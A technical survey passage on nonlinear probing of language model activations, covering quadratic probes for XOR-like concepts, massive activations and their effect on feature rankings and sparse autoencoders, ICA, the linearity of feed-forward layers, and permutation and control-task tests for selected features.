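Ranking the *products* by mean difference finds the XOR pair. This takes one matrix multiplication per class and produces about 8.4 million scores for 4,096 features, counting squares. With that many scores, 500 examples of each class, and a variance of 1 for every product, the largest difference due to chance will be about 0.33. The XOR pair has a difference of 2 and stands out easily, but a weak interaction would be hard to distinguish from chance. Searching all pairs among a few hundred plausible features is safer than searching all pairs in a layer.

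Even this fails for concepts that need three features at once, which can leave all the means and covariances unchanged.

### Where quadratic terms have helped

Lee and Kondor confirmed the arithmetic on synthetic tasks. In one, they hid an XOR in a 64-dimensional space by mixing its two inputs at random. A linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.501, and a full quadratic probe reached 1.000. They also built tasks that need a polynomial of a specific degree, from 2 to 8. Probes one degree too low always performed at chance, while probes of the right degree scored at least 0.985.

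Their main test on a language model used subject-verb agreement, which has the form of an XOR because it holds when both words are singular or both are plural. The researchers trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores per pair. The table shows the AUC of classifiers trained on these scores.

| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Linear and one product |
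|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

One product of two weighted sums improved AUC by 0.17 to 0.20. The full quadratic classifier did worse, even though it includes the single product as a special case. It overfitted, with 1,891 parameters for 60 scores and an AUC of at least 0.995 on the training data. Classifiers that used the raw activations of the two tokens did worse still, with AUCs 0.20 to 0.32 below the single product's. Reducing the activation to a few meaningful features before multiplying them worked much better than multiplying everything, which is encouraging for sparse probing.

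The gain was smaller on a safety task that used one score for the prompt's risk and another for refusal to detect when a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.906, and a classifier with a single product term reached 0.976. If the data had formed a balanced XOR, the linear classifier would have reached only 0.5, so one of the two mistakes was presumably much more common in the data than the other.

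Both tasks combine two simpler concepts by design. Quadratic terms have added much less for a single broad label. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) detected harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples, many of them written to evade detection. They averaged the residual stream over each prompt and trained a polynomial probe one degree at a time, starting with a linear probe and freezing the weights of each degree before adding the next, up to degree 5. The quadratic term used the tensor form with $R = 64$. The table gives F1 on the test set as a percentage.

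| Model | Linear | Bilinear | Polynomial, degree 5 | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.86 | 88.49 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.57 | 85.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 88.05 | 87.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 84.48 | 83.77 |

The bilinear probe is the closest to a plain quadratic one, although its quadratic part can never be negative. Its F1 score ranged from 0.66 points below the linear probe's to 1.54 points above it. The degree-5 polynomial gained between 0.04 and 1.35 points. An accuracy of 88% on 1,700 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so these small differences are uncertain, although testing the probes on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. Oldfield and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10% on particular categories of harm in some models. All the probes scored 9 to 13 points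 lower on the test set than on validation data, which suggests that differences between the two sets of prompts mattered far more than the shape of the boundary.

To limit the computation the extra terms require, the team proposes a cascade in which a prompt moves on to the next degree only if the prediction so far is uncertain. The cascade often came close to the full polynomial's accuracy with only slightly more computation than the linear probe.

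The products were harder to interpret. The classifier up to degree 2 gave a request for instructions on making a nuclear bomb a score of 18.11, which marks it as clearly harmful. The strongest pairs of coordinates contributed only 0.005 each, so no short list of pairs could explain the score. The researchers acknowledge that the combinations are dense and hard for people to interpret. They suggest using SAE latents, or allowing interactions only between a few important features, which would amount to a sparse quadratic probe.

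Zhu and Khalili also found no clear gain in detection. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts and tested them on harmful prompts from three collections.

| Probe | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92.9% | 0.997 |
| One product | 88.9% | 0.992 |
| Two products | 91.7% | 0.980 |
| Four products | 94.7% | 0.996 |

The probe with four products was the most accurate, but the linear probe ranked the prompts best. The linear probe's lower accuracy therefore comes more from where its threshold fell than from how well it separated the classes. Zhu and Khalili wanted the quadratic probe mainly for *steering*, changing activations to alter a model's behaviour. A linear probe's gradient is the same everywhere, while a quadratic probe's gradient, $2Qx + w$, depends on the current activation. Any advantage this gives in steering would not make the quadratic probe a better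 detector.

### Does the probe compute the concept itself?

A richer probe may compute the concept instead of finding it in the activations. If a layer represents $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, a quadratic probe can detect whether they are equal, even if the network never compares them. The probe's success would then be evidence that the layer represents $x_1$ and $x_2$, but not that it represents whether they are equal.

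The concern applies to the agreement experiment. Lee and Kondor always paired a subject with a verb from a different sentence, to stop the classifiers from exploiting clues about which sentence a word came from. The model never processed the two words together, so it could not have computed whether they agreed. The classifier made the comparison, and its AUC of 0.955 shows only that each word's grammatical number was easy to read. That is enough for a detector, but it doesn't show how Pythia handles agreement.

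Memorisation is a related risk and accounted for some of the accuracy of Antverg and Belinkov's Gaussian classifier. Stańczak and colleagues note that linear probes are popular partly because they are thought to resist memorising, but that other researchers dispute this resistance. In Stańczak and colleagues' tests, giving the latent-variable probe a hidden layer raised NMI only from 0.21 to 0.26 at 50 coordinates, and a second layer added almost nothing.

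Lee and Kondor reply that a probe's capacity is limited as long as its score is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. They prove that if the family of such scores must also stay the same under every invertible linear change of coordinates and every shift, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. For example, the family cannot include $e^x$, because stretching the axis turns it into $e^{2x}$, $e^{3x}$ and infinitely many others, and weighted sums of a finite set of functions cannot produce them all. Linear probes are therefore the first in a series ordered by degree, and quadratic probes are the next.

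A score with $p$ free weights can generally fit any labels on $p$ examples, so a full quadratic probe on 512 features could memorise 131,841 examples. Sparsity protects against memorisation better than finite capacity alone. Quadratic probes on 16 of 4,096 features have 153 weights each, and even with a free choice of the 16, they cannot fit every possible labelling of 1,000 examples. A linear probe on all 4,096 features can generally fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples.

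A quadratic probe on a few features has too little capacity to memorise its training labels, but it can still compute the concept itself, since XOR needs only one product. It should therefore be compared with a linear probe on the same features. If the linear probe does as well, the products are unnecessary. If only the quadratic probe succeeds, a researcher can run linear probes on later layers, where the network may have computed the combination and represented it as a separate direction. Finding that direction would be much stronger evidence that the network represents the concept than the quadratic probe's success.

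## Activations that are not Gaussian: what means and covariances miss

A quadratic probe derived by assuming that both classes are Gaussian uses only each class's means and covariances. These fully determine a Gaussian distribution, but real activations are not Gaussian. A concept can change the distribution of activations without changing any mean or covariance, and a few extreme values can distort the means and covariances.

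### The shapes of real features

A Gaussian variable has a symmetric distribution without spikes, and its values are almost never far from the mean. Fewer than one in a million is more than five standard deviations away. Most features in a network lack at least one of these properties.

Many features have distributions with a spike at zero. If the input to a ReLU neuron were Gaussian with a mean of zero, the neuron's value would be zero half the time, and most SAE latents are zero on nearly every token. These distributions are also skewed, with a long tail on the positive side only. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU whose output never falls below about −0.17, so the values of its neurons have similar distributions. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) counted a neuron in GPT-2 Small as active when its value exceeded 0.1. One neuron in the last layer was active on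 11% of 500,000 tokens and another on 78%.

Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

Excess kurtosis, $\kappa$, is zero for a Gaussian. A feature that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has $\kappa = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6$, which is 95 when $p$ is 0.01. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) found a direction in GPT-2 Small that responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298. An on/off feature with the same excess kurtosis would be active on only about one token in 300.

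### Massive activations

The most extreme departures from a Gaussian are massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* as a few values as much as 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in just two coordinates of the residual stream, on the first token of a text and on its first full stop or line break. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) counts a layer as having massive activations if its largest absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median.

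These values stay nearly the same whatever the input. Setting them to zero severely degrades the model's performance, while replacing them with their averages does little harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that the values act as fixed bias terms and concentrate the model's attention on the tokens where they appear.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a particular feed-forward layer, where a single coordinate of the input controls whether they appear. When that coordinate is extreme enough, the layer's output approaches a quadratic function of its input. A gated MLP can produce this behavior because each neuron's activation is a product, $\sigma(g)\,u$. Common choices of $\sigma$ leave large positive numbers almost unchanged, so for large positive $g$ the activation is roughly $g \times u$. If one large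 coordinate $m$ dominates both $g$ and $u$, the activation is roughly proportional to $m^2$, so doubling $m$ roughly quadruples it.

A few tokens with such values can account for most of a layer's variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. In Pythia-160M the share was 5% at the embedding, 59% after layer 2, 93% after layer 3 and 6% after the final normalisation. It stayed between about 4% and 5% throughout randomly initialised copies of the model, so training produces the effect.

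### How one extreme value changes a ranking

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. A useless feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. A useful feature has the same standard deviation, but its mean is 1 on positives and 0 on negatives. The table shows what happens to each if a single positive example has the value 1,500.

| Score | Useless | Useless, one extreme value | Useful | Useful, one extreme value |
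|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Standardised difference | 0 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.07 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Mean difference ranks the useless feature with one extreme value above the useful feature without one. The standardised difference avoids this mistake, but it ranks the useful feature with an extreme value almost last, because that value raises the pooled standard deviation from 1 to about 34. AUC hardly changes, because it counts 1,500 only as the largest value. A quadratic probe is even more sensitive to the extreme value, which raises the useless feature's mean square on positives from 1 to about 2,250.

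The pooling method determines which examples have massive activations in the probe's input. With last-token pooling in LLaMA2-7B, a one-sentence text could end on its first full stop, so the only token the probe uses would have a massive activation. With mean pooling, every text's average includes the massive activation at its first token, but the contribution shrinks as the text gets longer. A value of 1,500 adds 30 to the average over 50 tokens and 15 to the average over 100. The coordinate then varies with text length, which may differ between the classes for reasons unrelated to the concept.

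### Remedies and what they cost

Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. With a limit of 5, the useless feature's mean difference falls from 1.5 to 0.005. But clipping can also remove useful information, because rare large values may be the signal. If a researcher sets each feature's limit at its 99.9th percentile, any latent active on fewer than one example in a thousand becomes zero everywhere.

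Using ranks instead of raw activations limits the influence of extreme values without requiring a cutoff. Selecting features by AUC uses ranks implicitly and leaves the probe's inputs unchanged. Training the probe on ranks discards the distances between values, since 0.1, 0.2 and 50 become 1, 2 and 3. Ranking also gives most examples the same rank when a latent is usually zero.

Robust scaling subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This stops an extreme value from inflating the scale, but the value remains in the data. The useless feature has an interquartile range of about 1.35, so its mean difference is still 1.1 after scaling, compared with 0.66 for the useful feature. A ranking that uses means therefore needs clipping as well as robust scaling. Robust scaling also fails for most SAE latents, because a latent that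 is active on fewer than a quarter of the examples has an interquartile range of zero.

Row normalisation divides each token's activation vector by its length, which puts all tokens on the same scale. This discards any information in the length and shrinks the other coordinates of a token that has a massive activation. For example, if one coordinate is 1,500, a coordinate of 1 in the same vector falls below 0.001.

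Leaving out the first token is sometimes enough. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1's share of the variance without it, and again without special tokens, such as the marker that some models place before every text.

| Model | All tokens | Without first token | Without first and special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
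| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token works for GPT-2 and Llama but does almost nothing for Pythia and Qwen. The result also depends on how the researcher prepares the text. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without the opening marker, dropping the first token lowered PC1's share of the variance only from 98% to 91%.

All these corrections should be made only in the copy of the activations that the probe reads, because making them inside the network can greatly increase its prediction loss. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 value on every token with its overall average, Qwen's loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4 and Llama's rose from 2.6 to 4.6. Llama's loss did not change when they instead replaced each value with the average for its position in the text.

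### Three-way parity

Even with no extreme values, means and covariances can miss a concept completely. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the label be their product. The eight equally likely combinations are:

| Positive | Negative |
|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | (−1, −1, −1) |
| (+1, −1, −1) | (−1, +1, +1) |
| (−1, +1, −1) | (+1, −1, +1) |
| (−1, −1, +1) | (+1, +1, −1) |

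In each column, every feature is $+1$ twice and $-1$ twice, so it has mean zero and variance one. Any two features agree in two rows and differ in two, so their covariance is zero. Both classes therefore have zero mean and identity covariance, and the Gaussian formulas give $Q = 0$, $w = 0$ and $b = 0$. Logistic regression on the features, their squares and their pairwise products also gives every term a weight of zero. These linear and quadratic probes perform at chance, even though the cubic term $x_1x_2x_3$ equals the label.

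Better linear and quadratic rules exist. A linear rule that predicts "positive" when the sum of the three features is negative classifies six of the eight combinations correctly. A quadratic rule can predict "positive" only when the sum is $-1$, which classifies seven correctly. An exhaustive search that counted mistakes would find these rules. Standard fitting methods do not find them because they minimise a smooth loss, and no set of weights gives a lower loss than setting all the weights to zero.

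Searching for the cubic term directly takes a lot of computation, because a layer with 4,096 features has about 11 billion triples. Preselecting 16 features leaves only 560 triples, but a ranking of single features or pairs would include these three only by chance.

The example depends on an exact balance between $+1$ and $-1$. If each feature is $+1$ only 10% of the time, each has a correlation of 0.45 with the label, and a linear probe can detect part of the concept. Most concepts and latents are rare, so interactions between them will often have some effect on the averages.

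### Why linear fits often work anyway

Linear probes also work on many relationships that are not linear, and Stein's identity explains part of their success. If $x$ is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and $f$ is a reasonably smooth function, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, f(x)) = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)]$$

where $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient, the list of slopes of $f$ along each feature. Multiplying both sides by $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns the left side into the weights of the best least-squares linear fit. These weights equal the average gradient of $f$, however curved $f$ may be. For a probe, $f(x)$ can be the probability that an example with activation $x$ is positive. The identity needs all the inputs together to be Gaussian, whereas discriminant analysis assumes that each class is.

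The statistician David Brillinger used this in the early 1980s to study functions that depend on a single weighted sum, $f(x) = g(\beta^\top x)$. The gradient of such a function is $g'(\beta^\top x)\,\beta$, so the fitted weights are

$$\mathbb{E}[g'(\beta^\top x)]\;\beta,$$

a multiple of the true weights. If $\beta$ has three non-zero entries, the fitted weights have the same three, even though the researcher never had to know the shape of $g$.

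Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan extended the result in 1989 to other convex losses, including the logistic loss, and to elliptical distributions, which are stretched and shifted versions of distributions that look the same in every direction. Elliptical distributions can have heavy tails. For elliptical inputs, the average of any other weighted sum $b^\top x$ among inputs with the same $\beta^\top x$ is a linear function of $\beta^\top x$. With a convex loss, replacing $b^\top x$ with that average can't make the fit worse, because it removes variation unrelated to the label. Some multiple of $\beta$ therefore always fits at least as well as any other weights.

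The multiple can be zero, and then the fit reveals nothing. This happens when $g(u) = u^2$ and the inputs have mean zero, because positive and negative slopes cancel. The theorem does not cover concepts that depend on several weighted sums.

Individual activations are far from elliptical, but most weighted sums of them look more Gaussian than the activations themselves. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1984 that most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are close to Gaussian if the data vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Liu and Han found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They row-normalised a million activations from each layer, which makes the lengths equal, and then projected them onto 32,768 random directions. The projections had an excess kurtosis close to zero. Without the normalisation,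 a token with a vector 1,000 times longer than the others would be an outlier in almost every projection.

This theorem applies poorly to sparse probes, because they read a few selected coordinates instead of random mixtures of thousands. In the same comparison, SAE dictionary directions had clearly higher kurtosis than random directions.

### When the inputs are rarely active

Stein's identity can fail by a large factor when a feature is rarely active. Let $x$ be 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, and let $f(x) = \max(0,\ x - 5)$. The function is 5 when $x$ is 10 and 0 when $x$ is 0, so the best linear fit passes through both points and has a slope of 0.5. But $f$ has a slope of 1 when $x$ is 10 and 0 when $x$ is 0, so its average gradient is 0.01. The slope of the linear fit is therefore 50 times the average gradient, whereas the two would be equal if $x$ were Gaussian.

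The linear fit predicts $f$ perfectly on these inputs, but $f$ does not have a slope of 0.5 at any of them. If an intervention set $x$ to 4, the fit would predict 2, while $f$ would be 0. Assuming that $x$ is Gaussian with the same mean and variance would give a worse estimate of the slope. Such a variable would exceed 5 about four times in ten million, so Stein's identity would give a slope of 0.0000004, which would suggest that $f$ hardly depends on $x$.

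With two features, the direction of the weights can also be wrong. Suppose $f = \max(0,\ x + z - 5)$, where $z$ is a second feature, independent of $x$ and Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. The fitted weights are about 0.5 for $x$ and 0.01 for $z$, even though the function treats $x$ and $z$ identically and their variances are almost equal. A researcher ranking by weight would keep $x$ and probably discard $z$. That is sensible for prediction, since $z$ rarely affects the result, but it misrepresents how the function combines its inputs.

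### Using non-Gaussian shapes to find directions

Covariances have another limitation: they can't identify which directions in a layer are meaningful. Whitening makes this clear. It transforms the activations into

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu),$$

whose covariance is the identity matrix $I$. Rotating $z$ by any rotation matrix $R$ gives the covariance $R I R^\top = I$. Every rotation has the same mean and covariance, so these statistics provide no reason to prefer one set of axes over another. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses axes by their variance before whitening, which favours large signals whether or not they are interpretable.

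Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. Suppose two independent sources each have variance one and excess kurtosis 95. The mixture $\cos\theta\, s_1 + \sin\theta\, s_2$ has an excess kurtosis of

$$95\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta),$$

which is 95 when the axis lines up with a source and 47.5 halfway between them. An equal mixture of 1,000 such sources has an excess kurtosis of only 0.095, which is why random directions look Gaussian. If the sources were Gaussian themselves, the kurtosis would be zero at every angle and ICA would have nothing to go on.

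Liu and Han applied FastICA, an ICA algorithm, to the residual stream. It measures non-Gaussianity with the function $\log\cosh$, which is much less sensitive to extreme values than a fourth power. On a million raw activations from GPT-2 Small, the algorithm still met its usual stopping rule in only two of 12 layers. Row normalisation raised this to eight, and relaxing the rule to require only 95% of a layer's components to converge raised it to ten. When a layer still failed, Liu and Han halved the number of components and tried again.

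They labelled 150 randomly chosen components by hand and were highly confident of 127 labels. A second expert tested those 127 on new prompts and found that 121 were supported and six were partly supported. But the more non-Gaussian a component was, the shorter the stretch of text it tended to depend on, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Searching for non-Gaussian directions therefore favours words and short phrases over broader properties.

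Liu and Han compared ICA with other methods on SAEBench's sparse probing test. ICA components can be positive or negative, so they treated the two signs as separate features. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, probes on ICA components were consistently more accurate than probes on principal components and competitive with those on public SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, ICA also beat Matryoshka SAEs limited to small dictionaries.

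Neither PCA nor ICA loses information when it keeps all its components, so ICA's advantage comes from concentrating the relevant information in fewer coordinates. Its main limitation is that it finds at most as many components as the activation has dimensions, so it can't give every concept its own direction in a layer with superposition. An SAE can have many more latents than dimensions, but it must be trained on far more data.

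### Massive activations inside an autoencoder's dictionary

Massive activations also affect which latents an SAE learns. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on ten models, using several random seeds for each. They ranked the latents by how much setting each one to zero raised the model's prediction loss. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

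This happens because a dictionary can reconstruct a single large component in many ways. Let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $u$ a perpendicular direction, both of length one. One latent along $v$ can reconstruct $1{,}500v$ with a value of 1,500. Two latents along $(v+u)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(v-u)/\sqrt{2}$ can also reconstruct it, with a value of about 1,061 each, because their $u$ parts cancel. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active latents, so if it has latents to spare, training does not favor the single latent over the pair, and different seeds lead to different combinations.

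Such latents look misleadingly important because setting one of the pair to zero also adds a large error in a direction absent from the original activation, leaving $750v$ plus or minus $750u$. Delisle and Tan tested the explanation by penalising the sum of the latents' values, which is 1,500 for the single latent and about 2,121 for the pair. In GPT-2, this penalty raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across seeds from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

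PC1 also inflates the usual measure of reconstruction quality. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. If PC1 contains a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the unexplained share of the total variance. The public Gemma Scope SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues used are much less affected, with a median ratio between these two shares of at most 1.05.

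To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtracted the PC1 component before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred across seeds in the models that had the problem. Delisle and Tan also tested whether subtracting PC1 made latents easier to explain or better for probing. To test explanations, they had one language model describe each of the 100 most important latents and another use the description to predict where the latent would be active. The table gives the AUC of these predictions when a Qwen model wrote the descriptions and a Mistral model made the predictions. It gives probe accuracy as an average over four text-classification datasets, for probes that use 20 latents.

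| Model | PC1's share of variance | Explanation AUC, standard SAE | Explanation AUC, PC1 removed | Probe accuracy, standard SAE | Probe accuracy, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.52 | 0.72 | 78.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 0.47 | 0.73 | 75.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 0.55 | 0.73 | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 0.57 | 0.76 | 79.0% | 79.3% |
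| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 0.57 | 0.74 | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 79.8% | 80.1% |

Explanation scores improved substantially in five models but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The gains were smaller, between 0.05 and 0.11, when the two language models swapped roles. Scores for randomly chosen latents changed little, so the remedy mainly changed which latents ranked as important.

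Probe accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. One reason is that PC1 was of little use to the probes. On its own it gave an average accuracy of 38% to 40% on these datasets, compared with about 35% for random guessing. The selection method probably also limited the change. Delisle and Tan chose latents by the mutual information between the label and whether a latent was active, which ignores the size of the values. Ranking by raw mean difference might have been harmed more. Accuracy also changed more with last-token pooling, where removing PC1 raised it from 56% to 62% in Pythia-160M.

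### Approximating whole layers

Replacing a feed-forward layer with a linear or quadratic function tests how much of the layer's behaviour such functions can describe. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, used Stein's identity and related formulas to compute the best replacements directly from a network's weights, assuming Gaussian inputs. In a small ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. Removing the linear approximation's four strongest directions from the images reduced the network's accuracy to below 50%, so the linear approximation also captured directions the network relied on.

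MNIST is a favourable case because a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit, describes the images well. But the exact quadratic formula for such a mixture took too much computation, so Belrose and Rigg started from a fit for a single standard Gaussian and adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, made no assumption about the inputs. He recorded the inputs and outputs of every feed-forward layer in three small language models and, for each layer, fitted a linear map from inputs to outputs by exact least squares. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the output variance that the linear map explained on held-out tokens.

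| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have the same width, depth and activation function, but different layers are nearly linear in each, so training must determine much of the pattern. Within each model, the pattern was also stable across encyclopedia articles, a novel and mathematical puzzles, with correlations of at least 0.95.

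A high $R^2$ can come from one outlying direction, as it can for an SAE. In layer 2 of GPT-2, the linear map explained 99.6% of the total variance, but the median output coordinate had an $R^2$ of only 0.16. In layer 0 of Pythia-160M, it explained less of the total variance, 92%, but the median $R^2$ was 0.89, so the typical coordinate was much closer to linear. $R^2$ also doesn't reliably predict how replacing a layer with its linear fit affects the model. Replacing layer 0 of llama-160m raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 76 points despite an $R^2$ of 0.96, while the same replacement in GPT-2, with an $R^2$ of 0.79, raised it by 2.6.

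Whipp then tested whether products of features could explain what the linear fit had missed. He kept the linear part fixed and added a rank-16 quadratic term. The median gain in $R^2$ over the 36 layers was below 0.01, and the largest was 0.13. Across layers, the gain did not correlate with how much the linear fit had left unexplained. He tried only low-rank quadratic terms, so a richer set of products might recover more.

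Balogh tried higher degrees on GPT-2 Small. He also began with a linear fit, then reduced the layer's inputs to 50 principal components and fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the residuals. On the 10% of tokens where the linear fit was furthest off, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the remaining variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Sorting layer 9's tokens into clusters and fitting each separately did not help, as the best cluster reached an $R^2$ of 0.02. A cubic did better on paragraph breaks in layer 11, where it explained 45%.

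Higher-degree polynomials may still be useful despite these failures. A full polynomial of degree 7 in 50 variables has about 264 million terms, far too many to estimate from the 100,000 tokens in this test. In layer 9 the scores fell as the degree rose, as one would expect from overfitting.

Balogh argues that the layers work more like switches than like smooth curves. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, one neuron was active on 81% of the most nonlinear tokens and 0.4% of the most linear ones, while seven others showed the opposite pattern. Using only whether each of eight neurons was on or off, a predictor could tell whether a token was among the most nonlinear quarter with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 78.8% using their exact values. Always answering "no" would be 75% accurate, so neither did much better. GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large did not show the same clean pattern.

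Quadratic probes on a layer's activations can still be useful when a polynomial fits the layer poorly, because a probe doesn't have to reproduce what the layer does. The poor fit matters most for a concept that the layer computes. A quadratic probe on the layer's input may be unable to reproduce that computation, even if a linear probe on the layer's output could detect the concept.

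## Checking the selected features: chance, meaning and use by the model

A ranking returns as many features as a researcher asks for, even when the labels are random. The researcher therefore has to rule out chance, find out what the selected features respond to, and test whether the network uses them.

### How good an irrelevant feature can look

Suppose a dataset has 50 positive and 50 negative examples, and an SAE has 131,072 latents, all irrelevant to the concept, independent of one another and with a variance of 1. Each latent's mean difference then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/50 + 1/50} = 0.2$. A given latent rarely has a difference above 0.5, but the largest difference among all 131,072 is typically about 0.9, or 4.6 standard deviations. That latent would have an AUC of about 0.74 on these examples, and a significance test that ignored the other latents would give a p-value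 of about 0.000004.

Weak but genuine features rank below many of these irrelevant latents. If one latent had a true difference of 0.5, about 1,600 irrelevant latents would show a larger difference by chance. With 500 examples of each class, the largest chance difference would fall to about 0.3, and the genuine latent would almost certainly rank first.

Testing the selected features on held-out examples removes the bias toward features that scored well by chance. On 50 new positives and 50 new negatives, the winning latent's expected difference is zero again. The held-out test also covers far fewer features, which lowers the difference needed to keep the risk of any false finding below 5%. That threshold is about 1.0 for a test of all 131,072 latents, but only 0.55 for a held-out test of eight.

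Held-out data give an unbiased estimate of the probe's score on new examples from the same source if they played no part in choosing the probe. A good score doesn't show that every selected feature is useful, since a probe can score well with one useful latent and seven useless ones. It also doesn't reveal a defect that the training and test data share.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how well the whole procedure does when there is nothing to find. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the selection and fitting from the start, and records the score. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

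$$\frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

where $b$ is the number of shuffles that scored at least as well as the real labels. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Selection belongs inside this loop, as it does in cross-validation.

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, this test gives a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, however strongly the features correlate with each other. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, so the correlations between features are the same in every shuffled run. For example, if the 131,072 latents were 1,000 groups of identical copies, the largest chance difference would be about 0.7, and the shuffled runs would reflect this without any adjustment.

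The permutation test is invalid if it shuffles the labels of related examples independently. Suppose 100 passages come from five documents, two of them positive. Shuffling the passage labels independently treats the passages as 100 separate pieces of evidence. The researcher should shuffle the labels of whole documents instead. There are only ten ways to assign two positive labels to five documents, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, no matter how many passages each document contains.

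*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used shuffled labels more loosely, comparing probes for geographical facts with the average of ten shuffled runs. An average shows the typical score under chance, but not how much scores vary between shuffles. Ten shuffles also cannot give a p-value below 0.09.

### Control tasks

A probe for a property of words may simply memorise which words have it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed the random-label test that Antverg and Belinkov later used. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag, kept that tag the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Unlike shuffled labels, the random tags carry over to new sentences, so a probe can learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

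Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They measured it on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
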